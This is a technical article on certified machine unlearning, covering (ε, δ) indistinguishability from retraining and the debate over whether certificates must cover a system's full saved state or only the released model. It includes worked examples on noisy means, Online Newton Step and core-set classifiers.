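# Approximate machine unlearning defined by indistinguishability from retraining: (ε, δ) certificates for a model's full internal state

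## Forgetting as a comparison between two random models

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training examples from a trained machine learning model. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, trace the term to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang. Exact methods leave the model as if it had never been trained on those examples, while approximate methods allow a small difference. Researchers who offer proofs measure this difference with two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's data. A certificate is a proof that an unlearning algorithm stays within stated values of ε and δ.

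People sometimes withdraw data that has already been used to train a model. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million participants, notifies researchers when participants withdraw. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, reproduce one such notice, in which UK Biobank reminds the researcher that participants may leave at any time and "request that their data no longer be used". In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to have an organisation erase their personal data, subject to certain exceptions. A database administrator can comply by deleting a row, but this does not change a model trained on that row, because training has spread the row's effect over the weights, the numbers that fix the model's behaviour. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, note that attackers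 can extract information about specific training points from models trained in standard ways, so deletion from the database alone "may not accomplish much".

UK Biobank's current rules have the same gap. According to *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, from 1 April 2026 the platform operator enforces withdrawals by cutting off a researcher's access to files containing a withdrawn participant's data until the researcher completes an update. *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers keep and share a trained model, provided that nobody can use it to retrieve or regenerate participant-level data. Neither document sets out a step for a model already trained on the withdrawn record.

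### Exact deletion

A learner is a training algorithm, treated as a map from a dataset to a model. The map is usually random because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary between runs, so one dataset produces a distribution of models. An unlearner takes the trained model, the dataset and a deletion request, and returns an updated model. The forget set contains the points to delete, and the retain set contains the rest. Both terms are standard in current work such as *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). Write A for the learner, U for the unlearner, D for the dataset and x for a single point to delete. The two random models to compare are U(A(D), D, x), the model after unlearning, and A(D∖x), the model retrained without x.

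Ginart and colleagues call an operation a data deletion if, for every dataset and every point, the unlearned model and the model retrained without that point are equal in distribution. Every possible outcome is then exactly as likely after unlearning as after retraining. The weights need not match, since even two honest retraining runs would produce different weights. Ginart and colleagues' definition of a model includes stored metadata as well as the weights, which matters for the later dispute over whether a certificate must cover everything a system saves.

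Retraining on the retain set trivially satisfies the definition for any learner, so the difficulty is the time and money it takes. Mercuri and colleagues note that training a modern deep model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, and deletion requests arrive one at a time. Ginart and colleagues distinguish deletion, which is hard only because computing power is limited, from privacy, which is hard even with unlimited computing power. Even an operation that prints the entire dataset could support deletion, since after a request it need only print the dataset without the deleted record.

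Some learners allow exact deletion with much less computation. The clustering method k-means summarises a dataset by a few centres, each the average of the points nearest to it. Ginart and colleagues rounded the centres to a randomly shifted grid. Removing one point from a large average seldom changes the rounded value, so the deletion operation checks the saved computation and retrains only if a rounded centre would have changed or the deleted point was a starting centre. Across six datasets, this algorithm and a second one that splits the data into parts were on average more than 100 times faster than retraining after each of 1,000 deletions.

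Most learners have no such shortcut, so the same paper sketches an approximate version in its appendix. It requires the probability of any set of models under retraining to be at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the deletion operation. This bound applies in only one direction, so retraining might produce some models that the deletion operation never does, and an observer who saw one would know that retraining had taken place.

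### The (ε, δ) certificate

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave the two-sided definition that most later work uses. An unlearner performs ε-certified removal for a learner A if, for every dataset D, every point x in D and every set T of models,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[U(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D∖x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε.

The set T stands for any checkable property of a model, such as "the third weight exceeds 0.2" or "the model labels this photograph a cat". At ε = 0.1, the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models have a given property may differ by a factor of at most 1.11. This limit rises to 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5.

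The relaxed form, (ε, δ)-certified removal, requires for all the same D, x and T that

Pr[U(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖x) ∈ T] + δ, and

Pr[A(D∖x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] + δ.

Two random outputs that satisfy this pair of inequalities are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. Guo and colleagues describe δ conceptually as a bound on the probability that the pure ε guarantee fails. For example, an unlearner that retrains 99,999 times in 100,000 and otherwise returns the old model unchanged meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵. This is why δ has to be very small. In differential privacy, the usual choice is below 1/n for a dataset of n records.

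With ε = δ = 0, the definition reduces to exact deletion, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes. The probabilities are taken only over the random choices of the learner and the unlearner, and the guarantee must hold for every dataset. The standard reference is the model retrained on the retain set, though some authors use other random models.

The definition does not directly constrain how the model treats the forgotten example. If a retrained model would label a deleted photograph correctly because thousands of similar photographs remain, then a properly unlearned model should label it correctly too. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) makes this point against treating mistakes on the forget set as a sign of success. The guarantee does extend to anything computed from the released model, because a property of the computed quantity is also a property of the model. Mercuri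 and colleagues state the definition for the model's prediction at a single input instead of for the model itself. That version is weaker because it follows from the certificate on the weights but does not imply it.

### What an observer can tell

The numbers ε and δ become easier to judge as limits on a guessing game. An observer receives one model and must decide whether it came from the unlearner or from retraining. Any fixed rule for deciding amounts to a set T of models for which the observer answers "unlearner". The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that an unlearned model falls in T, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that a retrained model does. Applying the definition to T and to its complement gives

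(1 − TPR) + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ, and

FPR + e^ε · (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − δ.

Adding the two lines and rearranging leaves

TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, proved this bound for differential privacy, against an observer who knows every training record except one and has two candidates for the last. The proof uses only the inequalities above, so it also holds for unlearning. The bound cannot be improved in general, because *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that an attacker reaches it in some cases. The same inequalities also limit the true-positive rate at a given false-positive rate. *That which we call private* (2019) states this limit as e^ε · FPR + δ, but the other inequality gives a tighter limit when that value is near or above 1.

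| ε (δ negligible) | Largest TPR − FPR | Largest TPR at FPR of 1% | Largest TPR at FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 99% | 15% |

With a certificate at ε = 0.1, the observer can do little better than guess. A certificate at ε = 5 allows almost perfect detection, although an observer limited to one false alarm in a thousand would still miss most unlearned models. These are upper bounds on detection, and a particular algorithm's unlearned models may be much harder to detect than its certificate guarantees.

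In practice, an attacker is more likely to have a record and want to know whether it was forgotten than to want to know whether a model was unlearned or retrained. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, study an attacker who is given an unlearned model and must say whether some records come from the forget set or from a test set that the learner never saw. They average over all ways of dividing the data, which cancels any built-in bias towards certain records and gives every attacker zero advantage against a retrained model. Against an (ε, δ)-certified unlearner, the advantage is at most twice the bound above. The bound doubles because the argument uses two comparisons, first between a model that forgot one group of records and the model retrained without it, then between that retrained model and one that forgot the other group. When δ is negligible,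 the doubled bound reaches 1 at ε of about 1.1, so it does not limit the attacker's advantage at larger ε.

### Why close weights can still leak

Guo and colleagues reject a simpler definition, under which unlearning succeeds if the updated weights lie within some small distance of the retrained ones. Their counterexample is a linear regression on d training points, where point i has the input e_i, a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and the target value i. The prediction for e_i depends only on weight i. If training starts from zero, or penalises large weights, then weight i is non-zero when point i is in the data and exactly zero when it is not.

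Suppose an approximate unlearner shrinks weight i from about i to 0.001. The result is very close to the retrained model, but an observer who sees that the weight is not zero knows that point i was in the training data. This remains true if the weight is shrunk further to 0.000001. Weight i is zero with probability 1 in the retrained model and with probability 0 in the unlearned model, so the certificate's inequalities fail for every ε and every δ below 1.

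A large distance between parameters is also not evidence that a trace of the deleted record remains. Tu and colleagues note that parameter differences are sensitive to the randomness of training, and two models retrained without the deleted record may end up far apart. The leftover difference matters only if it stands out against the reference model's own variation. In the regression example, the reference has no variation, so even the smallest remaining difference reveals the deleted point.

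### Hiding a bounded shift with noise

The usual remedy is to add the missing variation on purpose. Suppose that unlearning and retraining, before any noise, end at two points no more than Δ apart, and that both then add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. For any δ between 0 and 1, the two results are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable with

ε = Δ²/(2σ²) + (Δ/σ)·√(2 log(1/δ)),

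where log is the natural logarithm. Neel and colleagues rely on this formula for their unlearning algorithms.

The formula comes from the privacy loss of a single output, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability density under one procedure and under the other. It measures how strongly the output favours one procedure as its source. For two Gaussians whose centres are Δ apart, the privacy loss follows a normal distribution with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and standard deviation Δ/σ. A normal variable exceeds its mean by √(2 log(1/δ)) standard deviations with probability at most δ. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), where the formula originates, shows that the δ needed for a given ε is no larger than the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε. Adding √(2 log(1/δ)) standard deviations to the mean therefore gives the right-hand side.

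As a simple example, suppose a system adds noise to the mean of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 and publishes the result. One contributor asks for deletion, and the unlearner leaves the published figure unchanged. The reference is the mean of the other 999 numbers, with noise of the same size. If x is the deleted number and m is the mean of the rest, the two means differ by |x − m|/1,000, so Δ is at most 0.001. For δ = 10⁻⁵, the square root in the formula is about 4.8. With ε = 1, Δ/σ can then be at most about 0.2, so the noise needs a standard deviation of at least about 0.005. This is less than the mean's sampling error, which is about 0.009 if the numbers are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

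Both the reference and the release must include noise. Without noise, the reference would be a single exact number. The noisy release would almost surely differ from it, so no certificate with δ below 1 could hold.

The formula may call for more noise than the certificate needs. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that noise levels set this way are never lower than those from a more direct calculation, and for the noisy mean an exact calculation reduces σ to about 0.0037. Some authors state their guarantees in terms of Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, with an order α above 1. According to *The Unseen Threat*, a bound of ε at order α implies a certificate with parameters ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1) and δ. For Gaussian noise, the best choice of α gives the same formula.

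Summarizing the comparison by ε and δ also loses information. With Δ = 0.001 and σ = 0.005, the true-positive and false-positive rates of the best possible observer of the noisy mean differ by about 0.08, while a certificate at ε = 1 rules out only differences above 0.46. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, therefore propose certifying the whole trade-off curve, which gives the smallest false-negative rate any test can reach at each false-positive rate. Their benchmark is the curve for distinguishing two normal distributions of unit variance whose means differ by a stated amount. They argue that plain ε-certificates require disproportionately large noise for models with many parameters. They also require the guarantee to hold with high probability over the data, rather than for every dataset. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual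 Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies the Gaussian criterion to the full sequence of models released over successive deletions, since an observer who collects them all may learn more than they would from a single model.

### Differential privacy is enough but not necessary

Doing nothing worked for the noisy mean because the release was already differentially private. A learner is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in a single record, the probabilities of any set of models differ by a factor of at most e^ε; the (ε, δ) version adds δ as before. If the two datasets are D and D∖x, the original model is already indistinguishable from a retrained one, so an unlearner that returns it unchanged performs certified removal. Guo and colleagues observe that if a learner never memorises its training data, there is nothing to remove. This result requires the form of differential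 privacy in which one dataset has one record fewer than the other. The other common form, which Humphries and colleagues use, replaces a record instead, so it only compares datasets of the same size and does not cover D and D∖x.

Certified removal does not imply differential privacy. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest stored one. It is not differentially private, since the model contains the data. Yet deleting an example from the store yields exactly the classifier that retraining would give, with ε = 0 and almost no computation. Differential privacy compares the learner's outputs on neighbouring datasets, while certified removal compares the unlearner's output with that of retraining. Differential privacy therefore protects everybody in the data, whether or not they request deletion, and certified removal protects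 only those who do.

Ginart and colleagues warn that relying on differential privacy alone to handle a stream of deletions calls for group privacy, a guarantee for several records at once. They note that this can greatly increase the noise, and that the standard constructions fix the group size at training time. In the noisy mean, ten deletions can move the true value by 0.01. If the published figure is left unchanged with σ = 0.005, the formula gives an ε of about 11.6, which is too large to give meaningful protection. Keeping ε at 1 would require ten times the noise.

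The unlearner can instead move the model most of the way to where retraining would end, then add enough noise to mask the remaining distance. Guo and colleagues call this certified removal and place it on a spectrum between retraining and differential privacy. If a correction that takes little compute cuts Δ to a tenth, a tenth of the noise is enough for the same ε and δ.

All of this needs a proven bound on Δ. Simple arithmetic gives one for a mean, but for a trained model the bound has to come from the loss, the function of the weights that training minimises. The proofs repeatedly use three properties of the loss. It is strongly convex with constant m if its upward curvature is at least m in every direction, which gives it a single minimum. It is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the weights by some distance changes the loss by at most L times that distance. It is smooth with constant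 M if the same move changes the gradient, the vector of slopes, by at most M times the distance.

Neel and colleagues prove that if the loss on each record is L-Lipschitz and m-strongly convex, then adding or deleting one record among n moves the minimum by at most 2L/(mn). For example, the mean of 1,000 numbers minimises the average of ½(θ − x)², a loss with m = 1 and, for θ and x between 0 and 1, L = 1. The bound on the shift is then 0.002, twice the true value. The bound does not apply when the loss is not strongly convex, as is generally the case for deep neural networks.

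## The view that everything saved must look retrained

A company that trains a model may save earlier versions of it, running statistics and logs, along with the weights it releases. Together these make up the saved state. On the strict view, a deletion is complete only when the whole saved state is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from what the system would hold if it had never trained on the deleted record. A proof of this is called a full-state certificate, while an output-only certificate covers just the released model.

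With enough noise, the published mean of 1,000 numbers satisfied a certificate at ε = 1 without any change. But if the operator also keeps a log of exact sums, 512.37 before the deletion and 511.96 after it, anyone who reads the log can subtract to find that the deleted number was 0.41. Erasing the later sum would not help, because anyone with the other 999 numbers can recompute it. Adding more noise to the published mean would not help either.

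The definition of exact deletion by Ginart and colleagues already includes the strict requirement, since it counts stored metadata as part of the model. In each iteration, their rounded k-means algorithm saves the centres before and after rounding, the random shift of the grid and the number of points in each cluster. If a deletion leaves the rounded centres unchanged, the algorithm keeps them but still corrects the metadata. Without that correction, the old unrounded averages could reveal the deleted point, as the old sum does.

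### Perfect unlearning

Neel and colleagues separated the two demands and named the strict one perfect unlearning. In their setting, the system starts with a dataset D₀ and receives a sequence of updates u₁, u₂ and so on, each of which adds or deletes one record. Dᵢ is the dataset after i updates. The learner A trains the first model, s₀ = A(D₀). At step i, the unlearner U takes the previous dataset, the new update and a starting model θᵢ, and returns

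sᵢ = U(Dᵢ₋₁, uᵢ, θᵢ).

This model, sᵢ, is secret. Outsiders see only the public model pᵢ = f(sᵢ), where f is a publishing function. In Neel and colleagues' algorithms, f adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight.

Their Definition 2.4 requires that, for every initial dataset, every update sequence and every step i,

f(U(Dᵢ₋₁, uᵢ, θᵢ)) ≈ f(A(Dᵢ)),

where ≈ means (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. Ordinary unlearning requires this when each update starts from the previous secret model, θᵢ = sᵢ₋₁. Perfect unlearning requires it when each update starts from the previous published model, θᵢ = pᵢ₋₁. The two definitions are otherwise identical.

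Both versions compare only published models, but one of them also protects the saved state because of what the system needs to keep between requests. If the next update starts from the secret model, the operator has to store that model. If it starts from the published one, the operator can discard the secret model after each release, leaving only the model that the certificate covers on the server. The dataset remains as well, but it no longer contains the deleted record, and a retrained system would hold the same records. Under this definition, the operator can discard the secret model but does not have to, and keeping a copy removes the protection.

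Estimating a mean shows how much a secret model can reveal. Suppose the system estimates the mean in steps, each of which halves the distance between the current estimate and the true mean of the data. The 999 remaining numbers average 0.5 and the deleted number is 0.9, so the secret model before deletion is 0.5004. The unlearner takes five steps from there and reaches 0.5000125. A little noise hides the remaining error of 0.0000125 in the published figure. But a thief who takes the secret model and the retain set, and knows the procedure, can subtract the exact mean of 0.5 and multiply the error by 32 to undo the five halvings. The result, 0.0004, is how far the deleted number had moved the mean of the 1,000 numbers. Multiplying it by 1,000 gives 0.4, so the deleted number was 0.9. If each update starts from the published model and the operator keeps nothing else, the server holds only a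 noisy figure and this calculation fails.

Starting from a noisy model takes extra computation, because the unlearner has to reduce the old noise before it adds new noise. Neel and colleagues prove that gradient descent can do this with modest computation when the loss is strongly convex and smooth.

### The case for covering the whole state

The main argument for the strict view is that outsiders may gain access to the server, by theft or by court order. In *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) give the example of Major League Baseball, which collected urine samples for a statistical study of drug use. Investigators later used the samples in a criminal case against a laboratory, which led to a breach of privacy for 104 players who had tested positive. Dwork and colleagues accept that even a very small secret store would make many private computations easier,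 but they reject it because "secret storage is vulnerable to the social pressures" from which they want to protect the data holder.

Neel and colleagues concede that an unlearner with a secret state requires additional trust in the security of the training system. With a full-state certificate, people who withdraw their data do not have to trust the operator to guard anything about them after the deletion, but they still have to trust the operator to carry out the deletion. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) point out that a dishonest data collector could always make extra copies, so they write their definition for honest collectors who want to know whether their own procedures work.

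A further argument concerns the system's future behaviour. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) observe in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* that a definition covering one output at one time does not constrain this behaviour. For example, a company could retrain from scratch for this month's release but keep the old weights and build next month's model from them. Definition 2.4 deals with this for planned updates by requiring the inequality to hold at every step. A full-state certificate also covers unplanned uses, because anything the operator later computes from the saved state inherits the guarantee.

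The strict certificate does not protect people who did not ask for deletion, because the retain set stays on the server, where a thief can read all of it. Neel and colleagues also note that an attacker who sees the model before and after a deletion may learn more about the deleted record by comparing the two, even when the system has no secret state. Garg and colleagues go further than Definition 2.4 by requiring that the collector's memory, together with everything other parties have seen, look as it would if the user had never supplied the data. A collector that has already shared the data cannot meet this requirement.

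### Pan-privacy and history independence

Neel and colleagues compare their distinction with one in differential privacy, where the usual definition covers only an algorithm's outputs and a stronger one, pan-privacy, also covers its internal state. Dwork and colleagues devised pan-privacy for streaming algorithms, which read records one at a time and can discard each after use. They consider two streams that differ only in one user's appearances, and they assume an intruder sees the algorithm's memory once, at any moment, and all its outputs. Pan-privacy requires the probability of any combination of memory and outputs to differ by a factor of at most e^ε between the two streams.

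One of their algorithms estimates what share of a population appears in a stream at least once. It keeps one bit for each person in a random sample. The bit starts as a fair coin toss, and every time the person appears the algorithm redraws it, with probability ½ + ε/4 of a 1. At ε = 0.5, the bit is 1 with probability 0.625 for a person who appeared and 0.5 for a person who did not, so an intruder who finds a 1 learns little about that person. Repeated appearances do not change the odds, because each draw replaces the last. Over a large sample, the algorithm can still estimate how many people appeared from the surplus of 1s.

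Protecting against repeated intrusions is much harder. For the same problem, Dwork and colleagues prove a strong impossibility result for finite-memory algorithms that face even two unannounced intrusions. Under continual intrusion, no algorithm can keep its error sublinear, however much memory it has. *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics* (Feldman, McMillan and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated unannounced intrusions in a different setting, where a user's device records occurrences of an event and must hide them even from an intruder on the device.

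*Connecting Robust Shuffle Privacy and Pan-Privacy* (2020) describes pan-privacy as protecting data contributors against future events. A full-state certificate offers similar protection, but only from the moment of deletion. Cohen and colleagues show that a model maintained by a suitable pan-private algorithm, such as the noisy mean, needs no update when somebody withdraws.

The strict view also comes from the study of data structures, the layouts in which programs store information. In 2001, Naor and Teague, in *Anti-persistence*, designed structures whose contents in memory do not reveal their history. They describe word processors that quietly keep old versions of a document as only the most egregious case of a general problem. A hash table, which computes a slot number for each item, is a less obvious case. If two items have the same slot number, say 5, a simple table puts the first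 in slot 5 and the second in slot 6. When someone deletes the first item, the second may stay in slot 6. Anyone who inspects the memory can then tell that another item once occupied slot 5. Garg and colleagues give the similar example of a server that stores files one after another. A gap can show the size of a deleted file and, if each user's files are stored together, who owned it.

Cohen and colleagues treat unlearning as a case of history independence, which requires that a data structure's memory layout reveal only its current logical contents. For a learning system, the layout is the saved state and the contents are the current training set. An adversary sends insertions, deletions and requests for predictions, choosing each based on earlier answers. The adversary then names another sequence that leads to the same training set, such as one in which the deleted records never appeared.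 The system's state must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the state it would reach by running that other sequence from scratch, even to someone who has all the requests and answers. They describe existing unlearning definitions as weakened forms of this one. Some cover only one output, and almost all assume that the requests do not depend on what the system has released.

### What a training system saves

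In Definition 2.4, only the dataset and a model pass from one update to the next. Neel and colleagues note that some of their algorithms also take "auxiliary information, that we elide here". Even their perfect version therefore covers less of a real system than the phrase "entire saved state" suggests. The table lists what such a system may hold.

| Saved item | What it is for | Possible trace of a deleted record | Treatment in Definition 2.4 |
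|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights | Starting point for the next update | Leftover shift towards the old minimum | Covered by the perfect version |
| Retain set | Input to the unlearner | Gaps or order in storage | Contents included, storage layout left out |
| Earlier checkpoints | Recovery after a failure | The old model itself | Left out |
| Momentum | Smoother training steps | Fading sum of past gradients | Auxiliary information |
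| Curvature matrices, cached Hessians and gradients | Faster training or deletion | Terms computed from the record | Auxiliary information |
| Shard models, each trained on part of the data | Updating only the affected part | Weights trained on the record | Kept secret and covered only through their published average |
| Random seeds | Reproducing a run | The exact noise added to a release | Left out |
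| Deletion counter | Setting the number of training steps | The number of past requests | Auxiliary information |

Saving the seed that generated the noise in a published model can undo the guarantee, because a thief can use the seed to regenerate the noise, subtract it and recover the secret model. Dwork and colleagues suggest using a forward-secure random number generator, whose current state does not reveal the numbers it produced earlier.

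The deletion counter is a milder case, and it occurs in Neel and colleagues' perfect algorithm. The number of gradient steps at update i depends on i, so the operator has to store the deletion count, which would be zero in a freshly retrained system. The algorithm therefore doesn't meet a literal demand that everything saved look retrained. But the deletion count doesn't identify anyone, and an operator could avoid storing it by always running enough steps for a fixed maximum number of requests. In a model with 100 weights, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and each step reducing the distance to the minimum by a tenth, the part of the number of steps that depends on i rises only from about 27 at the first update to 33 at the millionth.

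A deleted record's influence is harder to remove from models trained on separate parts of the data. A second algorithm by Neel and colleagues draws a random sample from the dataset, splits it into parts, trains a model on each part and publishes the average with noise. To delete a record, the algorithm replaces its copies in the sample with fresh draws, so that the sample has the same distribution as a new one. It then continues training only the models whose parts changed. The stored sample therefore keeps no trace of the deleted record, but the stored models contain no noise and started from weights that the record had influenced.

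Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, find the same gap in the standard definition of certified unlearning. The definition lets the unlearner read auxiliary statistics computed from the full dataset, but its inequalities apply only to the output model. Cohen and colleagues add that even definitions that cover the full state leave out how the system represents that state in memory.

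### A curvature matrix after a deletion

Optimizer memory fades in some training methods and accumulates in others. Momentum is a running average of past gradients. At a typical setting, where each step multiplies the old average by 0.9, a gradient's share falls to about 0.003% of its original size after 100 steps. Online Newton Step, a method for data that arrives one example at a time, has no such decay. After t rounds it holds the matrix

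Aₜ = λI + g₁g₁ᵀ + … + gₜgₜᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, λ is a small positive constant and gₛ is the gradient from round s. The method multiplies each new gradient by the inverse of this matrix, so it takes shorter steps in directions where past gradients were large.

If the operator deletes round s by subtracting its term, an old copy of the matrix and the corrected one differ by exactly gₛgₛᵀ, which is enough to recover the gradient up to its sign. In a linear model, that gradient points along the deleted input or directly away from it. The subtraction also leaves traces of the deleted example in later terms, because the learner computed those gradients at weights the example had already changed.

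*Shape of Memory* (Stewart, 2026) compared this matrix with the one that the learner would have built without the deleted data. Stewart ran a two-dimensional problem for 400 rounds with each of 20 random seeds, deleting the ten most recent observations at round 200. The usual measure of performance is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed weights in hindsight. On a drifting data stream, the Newton learner's regret returned to its earlier scale after 0.05 rounds on average, equivalent to a one-round delay in one of the 20 runs. Ordinary gradient descent, which keeps no such matrix, needed about 78 rounds. Yet the Newton learner's matrix still differed visibly from the one built without the deleted data.

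Regret is therefore a poor test of whether a system has forgotten, but the experiment is too small to support much else. A symmetric matrix in two dimensions has only three separate numbers, whereas the matrix for a model with a million weights would have about 500 billion. Stewart also tried six ways of shrinking the matrix at deletion, plus an untreated baseline. The average overshoot, meaning the largest deviation after the deletion, ranged from 1.03 to 1.43 across the seven settings, with standard deviations between 4.80 and 6.54, so their ranking means little. Stewart also describes the treatments inconsistently, first stating that the matrix's volatility is proportional to the strength of the treatment and then that it is greatest under the lightest treatments.

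Stewart did not try to recover a deleted observation from the matrix, so nobody yet knows how much an attacker could learn from the misalignment. The method would fail full-state certification regardless, because it adds no noise to its matrix.

### Guarantees against an attacker who takes the stored data

Lu and colleagues start from what such an attacker would find. They write the state of the system as a function I(D, F), which contains everything the system stores after training on a dataset D and deleting a forget set F. This includes the model, any stored examples and any auxiliary statistics. An algorithm satisfies system-aware (ε, δ)-unlearning if every dataset D has a subset D′ such that, for every forget set F,

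I(D, F) ≈ I(D′∖F, ∅).

The right-hand side is the state after training on D′ without the forget set and processing no deletions. D′ may depend on the data but must be the same for all forget sets. People's decisions to withdraw may also depend on the data, but not on the algorithm's random choices.

If D′ is the whole dataset, this is a full-state certificate that includes the auxiliary information. A smaller D′ relaxes the reference, because the system has to look as though it had trained on part of the retain set. Lu and colleagues justify this relaxation with a learner that picks m examples at random, trains on them and discards the rest. When someone withdraws, the system retrains on the stored examples that remain. This fails the standard definition, because the unlearned model has fewer than m examples, while retraining from scratch would draw a full set of m. But nothing on the server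 depends on the deleted record after retraining, and a thief cannot find the discarded examples there.

They apply the idea to linear classification, where a model separates two classes with a flat boundary. Their learner goes through the examples in order and keeps one only if those already kept do not cover its direction well. The model depends only on the kept examples, which form a core set. The rule for keeping an example uses its input but not its label. Removing some kept examples cannot improve coverage of the others' directions, so the learner would still keep the rest. Deleting an example from the core set therefore takes a short calculation that subtracts its terms, and deleting any other example requires no change.

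The result matches its reference exactly, with ε = δ = 0. For T examples with d features each, the core set has on the order of d·T^κ·log T members, where κ is a setting between 0 and 1. With a million examples, ten features and κ = ½, this is about 140,000 members, ignoring constants. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that, under the standard definition, exact unlearning for linear classification requires storing the entire dataset.

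Lu and colleagues also argue that using the smaller reference does not weaken privacy. Their theorem is that D′∖F never carries more information about the deleted records than the full retain set D∖F does. The proof treats the retain set as equivalent to two separate lists, the remaining points inside D′ and those outside it. But the two lists also show which points belong to D′, and that membership can depend on the deleted records.

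A small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose a dataset contains the points 1 and 2 and a third point that is either 3 or 4. The learner stores 1 and 3 if the third point is 3, and 2 and 4 if it is 4. After the third point is deleted, the server holds either 1 or 2, which reveals the deleted point even though the retain set is {1, 2} in both cases. Retraining on the single stored point would leave the same memory, so the system can satisfy the definition with ε = δ = 0 while revealing the deleted record.

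The protection that the relaxed guarantee gives therefore depends on how the system chooses what to keep. Choosing m examples at random is safe because the choice ignores what the records contain. The linear classifier's choice is less safe because it may skip one person's record when an earlier record points the same way. If the owner of the earlier record then withdraws, the core set may have a gap in that direction. Lu and colleagues reply that an attacker could never have known that the skipped record existed. But the person who supplied it does know, and with access to the server could infer that another record had once filled the gap.

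## The view that only the released model must look retrained

The standard definition of certified unlearning is easier to satisfy than the strict one because only the released model has to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a retrained model. The operator may keep anything that helps produce the released model, such as exact weights, curvature matrices or old checkpoints. On this view, keeping that material from outsiders is a job for access control, as it is for passwords or payroll records.

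Ordinary differential privacy, unlike pan-privacy, also leaves internal memory unprotected. Someone who publishes the noisy mean of 1,000 numbers still holds the numbers, but the guarantee protects contributors against everyone who sees only the published mean. A critic could answer that people who leave, unlike those who stay, have withdrawn their agreement to let the operator hold their data. But an operator who keeps training models has to protect the retain set anyway. A thief who can read the secret state can probably read the retain set too, and would learn far more from it than from a faint trace of one deleted record.

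### Trust in the server and privacy from observers

Neel and colleagues call the extra trust that a secret state requires "orthogonal to privacy". An intruder who breaks into the server can read the secret state, while an outside observer sees only the released models. Removing the secret state hinders only the intruder, since the observer can still compare the models released before and after a deletion. Adding more noise to each release hinders the observer, whether or not the server keeps a secret state.

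They also state that their released models are (ε, δ)-differentially private, and that a pair of models from before and after a deletion is (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private. The noise in their theorem is too small for this, because it only has to hide the distance between the unlearned and retrained models, which shrinks with every step the unlearner takes. Differential privacy requires enough noise to hide a record's full effect.

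Suppose a system estimates the mean of 1,000 numbers in steps that each halve the distance to the true mean, and the unlearner takes ten steps. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.00004. Deleting the number 0.9 from data whose other values average 0.5 moves the mean by 0.0004, or ten standard deviations, so the releases before and after the deletion are easy to tell apart. Differential privacy at the same ε would need a standard deviation of about 0.005. An operator can add that much noise with or without a secret state, so the two kinds of protection are separate. But an output-only certificate does not by itself protect against someone who compares releases.

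### What the secret state is for

Neel and colleagues' basic algorithm keeps the model's noise-free weights secret and publishes a noisy copy. One deletion moves the minimum of a strongly convex loss only slightly, so an unlearner that starts from the noise-free weights is already close to its target, and the same number of gradient steps is enough at every update. Starting from the published weights takes more steps because the noise moves them further from the target.

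The secret matters more when the loss is convex but not strongly convex, as in logistic regression without a penalty on large weights. Neel and colleagues make such a loss strongly convex by adding a penalty of m/2 times the squared length of the weight vector. A large penalty would pull the model away from the minimum of the original loss, so m has to be small. With a small m, gradient descent converges slowly. If the original loss is smooth with constant 1 and m is 0.01, each step is guaranteed to reduce the distance to the minimum only by a factor of 1.02, so halving it can take 35 steps. Slow convergence matters less for an unlearner that starts close to the minimum than for one that first has to remove old noise. Neel and colleagues report that their techniques do not appear to give useful perfect unlearning for such losses, and leave the problem open.

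Stored information can also replace the training data. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, let the learner keep a statistic T(S) of the dataset S and discard the dataset itself. People who withdraw hand their records, U, back with the request. The unlearner Ā works from U, the trained model A(S) and T(S), and must satisfy

Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ≈ Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U)).

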